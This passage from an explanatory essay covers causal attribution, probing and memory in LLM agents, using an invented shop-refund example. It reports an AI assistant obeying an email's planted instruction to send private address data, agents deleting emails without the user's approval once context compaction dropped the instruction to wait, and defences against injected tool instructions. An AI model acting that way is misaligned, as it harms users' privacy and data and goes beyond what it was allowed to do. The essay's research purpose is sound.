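The direction that controls a behaviour can also change with the prompt even when the behaviour doesn't. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors trained on the same data with seven types of prompt had similar average effects, although the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The same tendency to hallucinate might therefore have a different direction when the prompt contains the numbered list. A first check would be to train a new probe on the numbered-list prompts. If it also reached an AUC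 of about 0.80, the information would still be there in a form that the old probe couldn't read.

The format test also changed two things at once, because the model had to both read the list and write its answer in the new format. A better experiment would save the page, task and history at many steps and present each saved step in all four combinations of list format and answer format. This would show whether the drop came from reading the new format or writing in it. Steps that lead to a hallucination in one format but not in another would be especially useful, because the page and task would be identical, so a probe that detected only a risky situation couldn't tell the two outcomes apart.

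To separate the model from its harness, researchers could train a probe on several formats and test it on one left out of training. If the probe still predicted hallucinations, and steering along its direction still fixed them at a similar rate, that would be good evidence of a property the model keeps across harnesses. If new probes worked on the formats they were trained on but not on others, each probe's direction would describe the model only within the harness it was trained on. A developer who changed the format of the action list would then have to retrain and retest the probe before relying on it.

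## How can an agent's action be traced to earlier steps?

Any step of the kettle conversation may have contributed to the refund, and earlier steps also shaped later ones. For example, the policy was in the prompt when the agent issued the refund, and it had led the agent to write the note, which may also have contributed to the refund.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write an agent's history of observations and actions up to step t as

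H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

where o_0 is the initial prompt, the later observations are mostly replies from users and tools, and the actions include written reasoning and tool calls. The model draws its next action from a distribution π that depends on this history:

a_t ~ π( · | H_t)

The environment then changes and replies. If E_t is its state (here, the shop's orders, documents and balances), then

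E_{t+1} = f(E_t, a_t),  o_{t+1} = g(E_{t+1})

where f describes how the state changes and g describes what the agent sees of it. Because the action and the reply both join the history, an action can influence later ones in two ways, by staying in the prompt and by changing what the environment sends back. The agent's search request mattered almost entirely because of the reply.

### Direct and total effects

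Suppose the agent issues the refund with probability 0.95 at the last step of the recorded run. An analyst hides the policy document from that step's prompt but keeps the agent's note, and the probability falls to 0.93. This drop of 0.02 is the document's direct effect, meaning its effect when all the later history stays the same.

The analyst then goes back to the moment when the search returned its result, removes the document, and lets the agent continue with new notes and new tool results. Only 20 of 100 such reruns end in a refund. In another 100 reruns from the same point with the document in place, 95 do. The drop from 0.95 to 0.20 is the document's total effect, 0.75. The reruns without the document might look like this:

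| What the agent did without the document | Reruns | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Searched again and found the rule on the shop's help page | 15 | 14 |
| Assumed that the shop refunds damaged goods | 15 | 6 |
| Passed the case to a member of staff | 70 | 0 |

Both figures are right, because the two tests leave the agent with different information. When the analyst hides the document at the last step, the agent can still read the rule in its own note. When the analyst removes it at the retrieval step, the agent never writes that note. The total effect splits into two parts:

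0.95 − 0.20 = (0.95 − 0.93) + (0.93 − 0.20) = 0.02 + 0.73

The 0.73 is the indirect effect, which reaches the refund through the later steps.

An engineer who wants to shorten prompts by dropping documents once the agent has taken notes on them needs the direct effect. Here it is 0.02, which suggests that dropping them would be safe. A manager who wants to know whether the shop would have paid if the search had failed needs the total effect. Someone who saw only the direct effect might conclude that the agent had ignored the shop's rules.

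Adding up the direct effects doesn't solve the problem, because either the note or the document can lead to the refund without the other. If hiding only the note lowers the probability to 0.94, the two direct effects sum to 0.03, although the agent probably wouldn't have issued the refund if both texts had been missing.

### Revealing the history piece by piece

Rerunning an agent is expensive, so many methods work from the recorded run. Qian and colleagues split the history into components, each of which is one observation or one action. They reveal the components to the model in order and measure how likely the recorded final action a_T has become:

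ψ_i = log p(a_T | C_1, …, C_i),  g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}

The gain g_i is component i's score. For the refund, leaving out the agent's question to the customer, the numbers might be:

| Component revealed | Probability that the refund call comes next | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.01 | |
| "Nine days ago" | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Search request | 0.02 | 0 |
| Policy document | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| Agent's note | 0.95 | 0.46 |

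The document scores highest, as it does in the reruns. But the method cuts off the later history instead of holding it fixed or producing it again, so the gain is neither a direct nor a total effect. If two components contain the same information, the earlier one gets most of the credit. The search request scores zero because it adds no new information about refunds, although the agent would never have seen the document without it.

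The method then scores the sentences within each high-scoring component. If C is the history up to and including that component, a sentence s gets the sum of two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a_T | C) − log p(a_T | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a_T | s) − log p(a_T | C)

The terms with the full history cancel, which leaves log p(a_T | s) − log p(a_T | C without s). A sentence therefore ranks highly if the action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely given the rest of the history. Drop is a direct effect within the shortened history. Hold depends on a single-sentence prompt, which no harness would send.

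Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had designed for the purpose. In one, an assistant opened an email containing a planted instruction to send private address data to a stranger, and obeyed it. The planted instruction got the highest score. In another, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

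For ground truth, the researchers used the sentences that all five annotators had marked as most likely to have contributed to each action. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two items. The annotators also didn't rerun anything, so the test shows that the method finds sentences that people consider plausible causes, which may differ from the actual causes.

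### A benchmark of 1,351 runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on a much larger set of runs. These come from three existing test suites, including AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Each run ends in an action that serves the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. One method reveals the history in order, as Qian and colleagues do. The other, leave-one-out, removes one component from the full history and measures its direct effect, which is how much less likely the recorded action becomes without it.

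A language model helped label one component in each run as the primary cause. A program checked that the labelled cause came before the action, and a language-model reviewer checked whether the label made sense. The paper also mentions human review. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Action to explain | Runs | Revealing in order | Leave-one-out |
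|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The results for task actions are inflated by 117 runs in which the only candidates were the system message and the user's instruction. Both methods scored 100 per cent on those runs. On the other 292, revealing in order scored 46.9 per cent and leave-one-out scored 12.0 per cent.

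Leave-one-out did much worse when the cause was further back. For unsafe actions, it ranked the labelled cause first in 85.2 per cent of runs when the cause came immediately before the action, but in 36.8 per cent when other steps came between. Longer histories contain more wrong candidates, which probably explains part of the drop. But we should also expect a drop with any method that measures direct effects, because the agent has more chances to restate an early cause in later steps.

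Some unsafe runs also have labels for the steps that spread the attacker's influence (the attack chain) and the steps that carried out the unsafe action (the execution chain). In the AgentDojo runs, leave-one-out placed 80.4 per cent of execution-chain steps among its top three candidates, but only 23.3 per cent of attack-chain steps. The other two suites show the same pattern, although only 127 runs across all three have an attack chain.

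A method can work correctly and still score low on this benchmark. If the benchmark included the kettle run, the labelled cause might well be the policy document. Leave-one-out would then be marked wrong for giving the document a low score, even though that score correctly reflects the document's small direct effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. Labels made by reading a transcript can't show whether the labelled component has a large direct effect, a large total effect, or both.

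### One action, several questions

Parts of a single action can also have different origins. In the refund call, the decision to pay rests on the policy, while the amount, £40, comes from the order record. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the analyst's question part of the input to attribution. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action rests on, where a value in a tool call came from, how an earlier failure led to a later action, and what led to an unsafe action.

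Their method doesn't need access to the agent's own model. A small open-weight model, the proxy, reads the recorded history, followed by a choice between the actual action and an alternative without the part in question. For the amount, the alternative might be to proceed without committing to £40. Let M be the logit of the actual action's label minus that of the alternative's. The labels are just letters, so the researchers swap them in a second prompt and average the two results to get J. They then compute how sensitive J is to each token:

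a_i = ‖∂J / ∂e_i‖₁

where e_i is the token's embedding and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Sensitivity alone can favour text that has little to do with the question, so the method multiplies it by exp(R_i / τ). R_i is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and τ controls how much this counts. A component's score is the sum over its tokens, divided by the square root of their number. Three proxies rank the components, and another small model chooses the source when they disagree about the top one.

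Each sensitivity approximates the direct effect of a small change to one token on the proxy's answer to a multiple-choice question, with the rest of the recorded history held fixed. It doesn't measure the effect on the agent's action, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to identify causes inside the acting model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 drafted the labels, and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2 per cent of the 109 cases they both examined. Across the benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6 per cent of the labelled sources, usually because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers settled these cases by discussion. A "source" is the place where the relevant information first took effect. The labels therefore record where the information came from, but no one tested what would have happened without it.

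On 1,041 questions, the method found the right source 64.5 per cent of the time. The best of the general-purpose models that the researchers prompted directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60.4 per cent. The averages conceal large differences:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy the action rests on | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How an earlier failure led to the action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
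| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the method got the origin of a value wrong, it picked out a later mention of the same information 73.3 per cent of the time. In one run, a tool returned the postcode 77242 at step 12, and the agent used it at step 17 and again in the action under study. The method identified step 17 as the origin instead of step 12. The same problem arises in the example of the note and the policy document, because measuring sensitivity does not in itself favour an original over a copy.

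The question affects the ranking. The researchers used the same 40 runs and actions and changed only the question. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The original question scored 0.671, a vaguer one 0.510, and a question about another aspect of the action 0.355. The question about another aspect scored 0.695 when judged against its own correct source.

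In a separate test on runs by Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and colleagues found that some proxies ranked sources better than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, even though they often chose different actions. This helps auditors who can't access an agent's model. It also suggests that the method mostly detects which text is relevant to the question. If the labels depended on how Qwen3.5-9B made its decisions, that model should have had an advantage over the proxies.

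### Errors that are more common in failed runs

Another approach compares many runs. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) contrast this with attribution for ordinary classifiers in *From Features to Actions*. They trained a logistic regression to identify computing jobs from the words in job advertisements, and measured how similar the ranking of important words stayed under small changes to the data. The Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. For a small neural network on the same task, it was 0.61.

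The study had GPT-5 read agent transcripts and flag six kinds of problem without being told whether each run had succeeded. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking, such as losing track of a booking's details, in 52.6 per cent of failed runs and 19.4 per cent of successful ones. The study concludes that attribution works for static predictions, but that diagnosing agents requires transcripts.

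The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A correlation of 0.86 shows that the explanations are stable, not that they are correct, and it isn't on the same scale as a ratio of error rates. The researchers applied attribution to a second logistic regression that predicted success from the six flags, rather than to the text that an agent read before it acted. The results therefore show how that regression uses the flags.

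The ratio is based on few runs. The percentages are consistent with 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the study elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Using the first set of counts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 6.3, and this doesn't adjust for the six kinds of problem the researchers examined. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, state-tracking errors were slightly less common in failed runs (45.2 per cent) than in successful ones (50 per cent), but only two runs succeeded, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

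Even a precise ratio wouldn't show that state-tracking errors cause failures. Difficult bookings could cause both, and a run that is already failing gives an agent more opportunities to lose track. The airline results are another reason to avoid a causal reading. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45.2 per cent) than in failed ones (31.6 per cent), though incorrect calls presumably don't help an agent succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents which attempt more complex tool use may make more such errors and recover from them.

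The correlation is still useful for deciding what to investigate. An engineer could find the first inconsistent statement in each failed run, correct it, and let the agent continue. If the corrected runs succeeded more often than uncorrected reruns from the same point, that would be good evidence that the inconsistencies contributed to the failures.

### Running the agent again

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures total effects for agents that search for documents. It describes deleting one of the ten documents a search returned, keeping everything before that search the same, and replaying the rest of the run. It repeats this for every document at every search step. According to its title, a document's usefulness in a single retrieval doesn't predict its causal usefulness over the whole search.

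The paper attributes every later difference to the deleted document, which is correct only if the replay is deterministic. If the agent samples its tokens, two replays with identical documents can differ. An analyst then needs several replays with the document and several without it. For an agent that searches five times, replaying each deletion 20 times would take 1,000 runs, plus the controls.

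Chance is a greater problem for *CausalFlow* (2026), which looks for the steps responsible for a failed run. A language model proposes K corrections to a step, and the agent reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. Suppose the original run was unlucky, and any rerun from this step has a 20 per cent chance of success whatever the correction. With five corrections, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, so a harmless step would probably be counted as responsible. Rerunning from the same step without a correction would show how often the agent succeeds anyway. The method is more convincing as a way to find repairs, because it identifies a change after which the agent succeeded at least once.

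Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead lets the same model write the step again and compares the distributions of outcomes, much as resampling does for sentences of written reasoning. However, this can make steps before a mistake look responsible for it. Suppose the agent mistypes the refund as £400 at its fifth step in one run out of ten. Rerunning from any of the first four steps avoids the mistake 90 per cent of the time, so all four would appear responsible. The analyst can locate the mistake by estimating the chance of failure just before and just after each step of the recorded run. It stays at 10 per cent until the fifth step and then jumps to 100. Shah's method includes a rule for this confound and uses Shapley values for steps that interact. He validated it on synthetic cases with known causes, which provide a firmer ground truth than human judgement, though causes may be less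 clear-cut in real agents.

Even a well-controlled rerun doesn't quite show what would have happened on Monday. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a study of causal reasoning in language models, divides a counterfactual into three steps: inferring the hidden circumstances of the actual case (abduction), changing one thing (intervention), and working out the result (prediction). For an agent, the hidden circumstances include the random draws behind each token and the state of the shop's systems. Reruns with new draws skip abduction, so they show that the agent issues a refund in 20 per cent of runs without the document, but not whether Monday's run would have been one of them. Reusing the original random numbers helps only until the rerun's text diverges from the original, because after that the same numbers apply to different choices.

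### When the environment has changed

Rerunning also requires an environment. If an analyst reruns the kettle conversation on Friday, the policy will have changed, the order will already have a refund, and a successful run might pay the customer twice. The shop would need a copy of its systems as they were on Monday. It would also need someone to play the customer, because the agent may ask a question she never answered.

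In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue from a study of web agents that these conditions undermine standard interpretability methods. A website can respond differently after an update or during maintenance, so the same activations and click can lead to different outcomes. Runs also diverge quickly. When the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from the list of available actions, the agent invented a missing page element in only 38 per cent of cases and otherwise chose another valid action. After one step, the original and altered runs were usually on very different pages.

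Activation patching needs matching positions in similar prompts. It works at the step where the analyst removes an action, because the prompts for the two runs differ only in that action. It doesn't work at later steps, where the runs are no longer comparable in this way. Measuring total effects doesn't require matching steps, since the analyst can count how many runs complete the task with and without the action, whichever pages they visit.

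Replaying recorded tool results avoids the need for a live environment, but answers a narrower question. After removing the policy document, an analyst has three options:

| Held fixed | Produced afresh | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| All later steps | The final action | The direct effect |
| Recorded tool results | The agent's later steps | Effects through the agent's own writing, with the same replies from the environment |
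| Nothing | The agent's later steps and new tool results | The total effect |

The recording contains results only for calls that the agent made in the original run, so it has no reply for the 15 reruns in which the agent searched again and found the help page. The analyst must stop the run, invent a reply or query a real system, and each choice can change the estimate.

For some purposes, it is enough to ask what caused the agent's next action. *AgentSentry* (2026) is a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. It keeps the recorded tool result fixed, replaces the user's message with a neutral one, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. It then repeats the test with both the original and neutral messages, after removing suspicious content from the tool result. If the agent still proposes a payment when the message is neutral, but not when the tool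 result is clean, the tool result is probably causing the payment. The defence doesn't need to simulate the rest of the run because it only has to judge the next action before it happens.

### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

How far back an analyst needs to look depends on the kind of failure. Aghzal and colleagues call a failure surface-level if the model writes something incorrect at one step, such as a malformed argument or an action with a missing bracket. The error is visible in the output, and a single forward pass may be enough to explain it. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may be well formed, but the agent makes a wrong decision or the error develops over several steps. For example, an agent that had to find a footballer's World Cup statistics on espn.com searched the web for his name, clicked on a result and ended up on Wikipedia.

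Existing interpretability methods work better on surface-level failures than on trajectory-level ones. A trajectory-level failure may begin several steps before anything looks wrong, so a researcher who examines the step where the error appears may be looking at the wrong forward pass.

Aghzal and colleagues treat their web agent's invented page elements as trajectory-level failures, because these errors seem to come from a general plan to search that doesn't fit the page. But a harness can detect each error immediately by checking the list of available actions, and steering at a single position corrected most of them, so they look at least partly surface-level. The researchers accept that the distinction isn't strict and that some failures fall in between.

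The same wrong tool call can result from an error in the pass that wrote it or from an error in an earlier step. Suppose the agent refunds £400 for the £40 kettle. If the order record says £40, the agent copied the amount incorrectly, and the pass that wrote the extra zero is the one to examine. If an earlier tool returned the price as £400, the agent copied it correctly, and examining that pass won't reveal a mistake. Checking the order record against the shop's price list would show which happened, without access to the model.

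## Does memory belong to the model or to its environment?

An earlier step can affect a later one only if something carries information between them. The network itself is stateless, so that information must be stored in one of five places.

| Where it persists | Who writes it | Can people read it? | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The operator, users, tools and the model | Yes | Edit or remove a passage; resample the model's own text; patch activations |
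| Summary that replaces older context | Usually the model, at the harness's request | Yes, unless the provider encrypts it | Restore a missing fact; generate the summary again |
| External store | The agent, sometimes also staff | Usually | Edit, hide or delete a record; change which records come up |
| Weights updated during use | A training procedure | No | Go back to earlier weights; retrain without a given conversation |
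| Messages from other agents | Those agents | Text, yes; activations, no | Edit, withhold or swap a message |

The weights usually stay fixed while an agent is in use, but a developer could keep training them. Suppose the shop retrained its model every night on the day's conversations. Monday's refund could then influence Friday's answers without appearing in any prompt, so an analyst could not test its effect by deleting a sentence. The analyst could instead retrain the model without Monday's conversations to see what they had contributed. The version of the weights would also become an input, because the same prompt could produce different logits on different days.

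*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent's memory as state that we interpret as part of its continuing identity, and asks whether it is still the same agent if that memory moves to a new substrate. The shop can choose a boundary without answering that question. If it replaces the model but keeps the notes, the new model will also read the outdated 30-day rule, whereas deleting the notes removes the rule even if the model stays. Someone predicting the next refund should therefore count the notes as part of the system, while someone comparing two models should give both the same notes and treat them as input.

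### One fact from message to payment

Many harnesses compact a conversation when it approaches the context limit. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it, the harness sends the model the whole history with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), this removes 90 to 99 per cent of the tokens.

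In an invented example, a café owner spends a morning going through dozens of faulty items with the shop's agent and mentions her bank account early on.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Her message, 12 October | "Our new account opens on 1 November. Until then, please send refunds to the old one." |
| Summary, later that day | "Customer has a new account for refunds." |
| Note that the agent saves from the summary | "Café: send refunds to the new account." |
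| Start of a new conversation, 20 October | The same note, which the harness has retrieved |

On 20 October the agent sends a refund to an account that isn't open yet, because the summary kept the general point but lost the date. Such losses are typical, since *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists specific values and exceptions to general rules among the first things that compression discards.

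Suppose an analyst examines only the last context window, from 20 October. Attribution would correctly assign much of the responsibility to the note, but the note would look like any other text the harness supplied, such as a policy written by staff. The analyst might conclude that the agent followed a bad instruction from outside and recommend stricter checks on incoming text. If the analyst drew the boundary around both conversations, the note would count as the agent's own earlier output, and the analyst could see that the error arose when the model wrote the summary.

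Nothing in the last window could have revealed this. *KVMem* (2026) gives the reason in a formula. If C(H) is the compacted version of a history H, there can be two histories such that

C(H₁) = C(H₂),  H₁ ≠ H₂

The café owner's summary would have been the same if her new account had already been open. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) likewise warns that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

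An analyst who has the original history can resample the summary to see whether the omission was typical or due to chance. If it was typical, the shop should change how it asks for summaries. The analyst can also add the date to the stored note and rerun the later conversation to test whether the agent would have used the date.

Losses accumulate over repeated compactions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is both the agent's only record of the history it replaced and the input to the next summary. If each round had a 0.8 probability of keeping a given fact, independently of the other rounds, the fact would have a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, probability of surviving five rounds. The agent could recover a lost fact only from another source, such as a file or the user.

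A record of each note's origin would make such errors easier to trace. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends that every action include a reference to the records that justified it, so that someone who finds a bad record can also find the decisions that relied on it. The café's note would also need a reference to the original message rather than the summary, because the date was already missing from the summary.

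### Instructions that a summary drops

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a summary leaves out an instruction. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted instruction to continue, but no approval to delete anything.

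The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37 per cent). The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue. If each seed produced one summary, the comparison rests on 20 summaries and is less precise than it would be with 100 separate ones.

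The message to continue may have encouraged some deletions, because the agent received it only after compaction. But when that message restated the instruction, with the same summaries and inbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the effect. A summary may also change behaviour through what it adds, since deletions still occurred in those 13 sessions. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

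Wang and colleagues also placed 15 different instructions in long chat, tool-use and research histories. The compactors they tested kept 17 per cent of them on average. Retention depended heavily on the setting, ranging from 6.7 to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. It reached about 90 per cent in the tool-use setting when histories were only 10,000 tokens long. The chat histories joined an average of 128 unrelated conversations, so a compactor could reasonably have treated an instruction from the first one as no longer applying. That can't be the whole explanation, because no compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints that already existed in coding agents' runs. Extracting instructions separately and appending them to the summary raised retention above 90 per cent in all three settings.

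Measuring what a summary retains requires being able to read it. OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* describes encrypted items that carry forward "key prior state and reasoning" but aren't meant for people to interpret. A developer can test whether the agent still follows an instruction, but can't look for the instruction in the item or restore a missing word.

### When a conversation changes what a direction means

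A conversation can change how the network represents a fact, even when the whole conversation stays in the context window. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activations while the network processed the "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

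For each question q, let φ(q, a⁺) be the probe's logit for the factual answer and φ(q, a⁻) its logit for the other answer. The researchers summarised the probe's performance as

margin = Σ_q [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Suppose the probe gives the factual answer to one question a logit of 3 and the non-factual answer a logit of −1. The question adds 4 to the margin. If the logits later become −2 and 1, the question adds −3. When the margin is negative, the probe tends to rate the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones.

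The researchers began with a conversation in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers on purpose. After a few exchanges, the margin turned negative. Because the probe might have been tracking which answer suited the situation, they added opposite-day examples to the training data and trained a new probe. They tested it on a conversation about the model's consciousness and on another in which the model endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

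The new probe still classified generic questions correctly throughout both conversations, but its margin turned negative for questions about the topic being discussed. Some of that stability on generic questions was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the network layer partly by how well it classified them in these same conversations, but the pattern was similar in later layers. The accuracy of the model's own answers to questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8 per cent with no prior conversation to zero at the end, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

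Gemma had not written either conversation. The researchers replayed existing scripts as though it had. When they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies, they got similar results. Whether Gemma wrote the earlier text therefore seems to matter little here, and the role the text assigns to the model seems to matter more. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side each copy took. It changed much less after the model appeared to have written a science-fiction story at the user's request.

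Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a role without fundamentally changing its knowledge or beliefs. The results, particularly the rapid reversals in the argument, fit this account but don't establish it. The researchers tested few conversations and didn't identify the mechanism. They also read the activations after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't easily test whether those activations would have caused it.

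The usual checks may not reveal that a probe trained on early turns has failed. A developer could test it late in a conversation on generic facts, find it accurate, and still get reversed readings about the subject of the conversation. The probe might still predict the model's answers about chakras, but it would no longer be an independent check on whether those answers are true. Validation should therefore include questions about the conversation's topic, asked as late in a conversation as the developer intends to use the probe.

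The effect of steering can also depend on the earlier conversation. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that, when used for steering, made the model more likely to answer yes when there was no prior conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering in the same direction made the model more likely to answer no. After the consciousness conversation, it still made yes more likely, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

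### One model in two harnesses

The form of memory a harness provides can also change how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent must discover the rules and goals by playing. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

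| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, which people can read. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which compacts long conversations and preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize can't see. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

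The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels, but the difference is at least 35.9 points at every level. ARC Prize reports single runs instead of averages, which might help explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. But chance is very unlikely to explain differences of this size in the same direction at all six levels.

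So the score of 99.9 per cent describes Astra together with its harness. The model matters too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. We can't divide Astra's best score into a part due to the model and a part due to the harness, because the harness may help one model more than another.

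The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the harness was responsible, because preserved reasoning and compaction changed together. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the same two features together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the context was full. OpenAI describes how each feature seemed to help, but gives no score for either one alone.

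The gap may also exist partly because the Standard harness differs from the conditions the model was trained in. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available, so Astra may be less practised at recording everything it needs in visible notes. The gap might be smaller for a model that had practised taking notes.

Running Astra with each feature alone would separate their effects. A researcher with access to the preserved reasoning could test whether its content matters by replacing it with reasoning from a different game. If the score stayed high, the benefit would have come from something other than what Astra had learned about the current game.

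### Agents that exchange activations

Other agents' messages are also a kind of memory, and they may be recorded outside the context of the agent under study. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a shared message board. An analyst who read only one agent's context would have missed much of that coordination.

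Those messages were text, but some newer systems let agents pass on their key-value caches, the keys and values that the network has already computed for a text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that the receiver can resume as if it had read the sender's context itself. In LatentMAS, one such system, all the agents use the same model, and the harness places the sender's cache before the receiver's own at every layer. The sender can also reason in activations, as COCONUT does, and pass on the resulting "latent thoughts" with the cache.

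*KVMARK* (2026) credits this exchange with removing a bottleneck in text-based communication and with consistent gains in accuracy. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the receiver uses the content of the cache. They ran LatentMAS with the right cache for each question and then with a cache from a different question, and measured

τ = E[Y | right cache] − E[Y | mismatched cache]

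where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both conditions use the same set of caches in a different order, so a difference must come from which cache reaches which question.

In one test, only the sender was given a list of four invented names, each paired with an invented word. The receiver was given one of the words and had to identify the name paired with it. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache from a list that couldn't answer the question, it scored about 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With a mismatched cache, taken from another question, it scored 11 per cent, so τ was 89 points. This was worse than guessing because in about 64 per cent of cases it gave the other question's correct answer. The cache therefore carried specific facts, and the receiver used them even when they were wrong.

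On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, it hardly mattered whether the cache matched the question. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 per cent on school mathematics with either a matching or a mismatched cache. On medical questions, a mismatched cache lowered the score by only 0.4 points, but a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7. A researcher who compared only the matching cache with zeros might have concluded that the agents were sharing useful thoughts about the question. In all seven benchmark tests with Qwen models, the results were precise enough to rule out a benefit from the matching cache as large as the 2.8-point gain over text that the LatentMAS paper reported. Two tests with a Mistral model also found no benefit, but less conclusively.

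The results also don't apply to every system that shares caches. On the same kind of private list, Cheng and colleagues found a benefit of only about 9 points in KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some layers, and no clear benefit in C2C, which translates one model's cache for another.

Suppose the shop used a system like LatentMAS. One agent reads the order record and passes its cache to a second agent, which issues the refund. The second agent's transcript would contain the customer's request and a payment of £40, but no earlier mention of £40. If the harness passed on the cache from another customer's order, the agent might pay that customer's amount, and the transcript wouldn't show the mistake. Attribution over the second agent's text couldn't find the cause, because the amount came from the cache.

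If we treat the two agents as one system, the cache is an internal state that adds nothing to the first agent's input, but it is a separate input to the second agent alone. Swapping caches can show that the amount came from the first agent, but finding where the cache stores it would require probes or patching, because there is no message to read.

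## Do a model's activations reveal more than the transcript?

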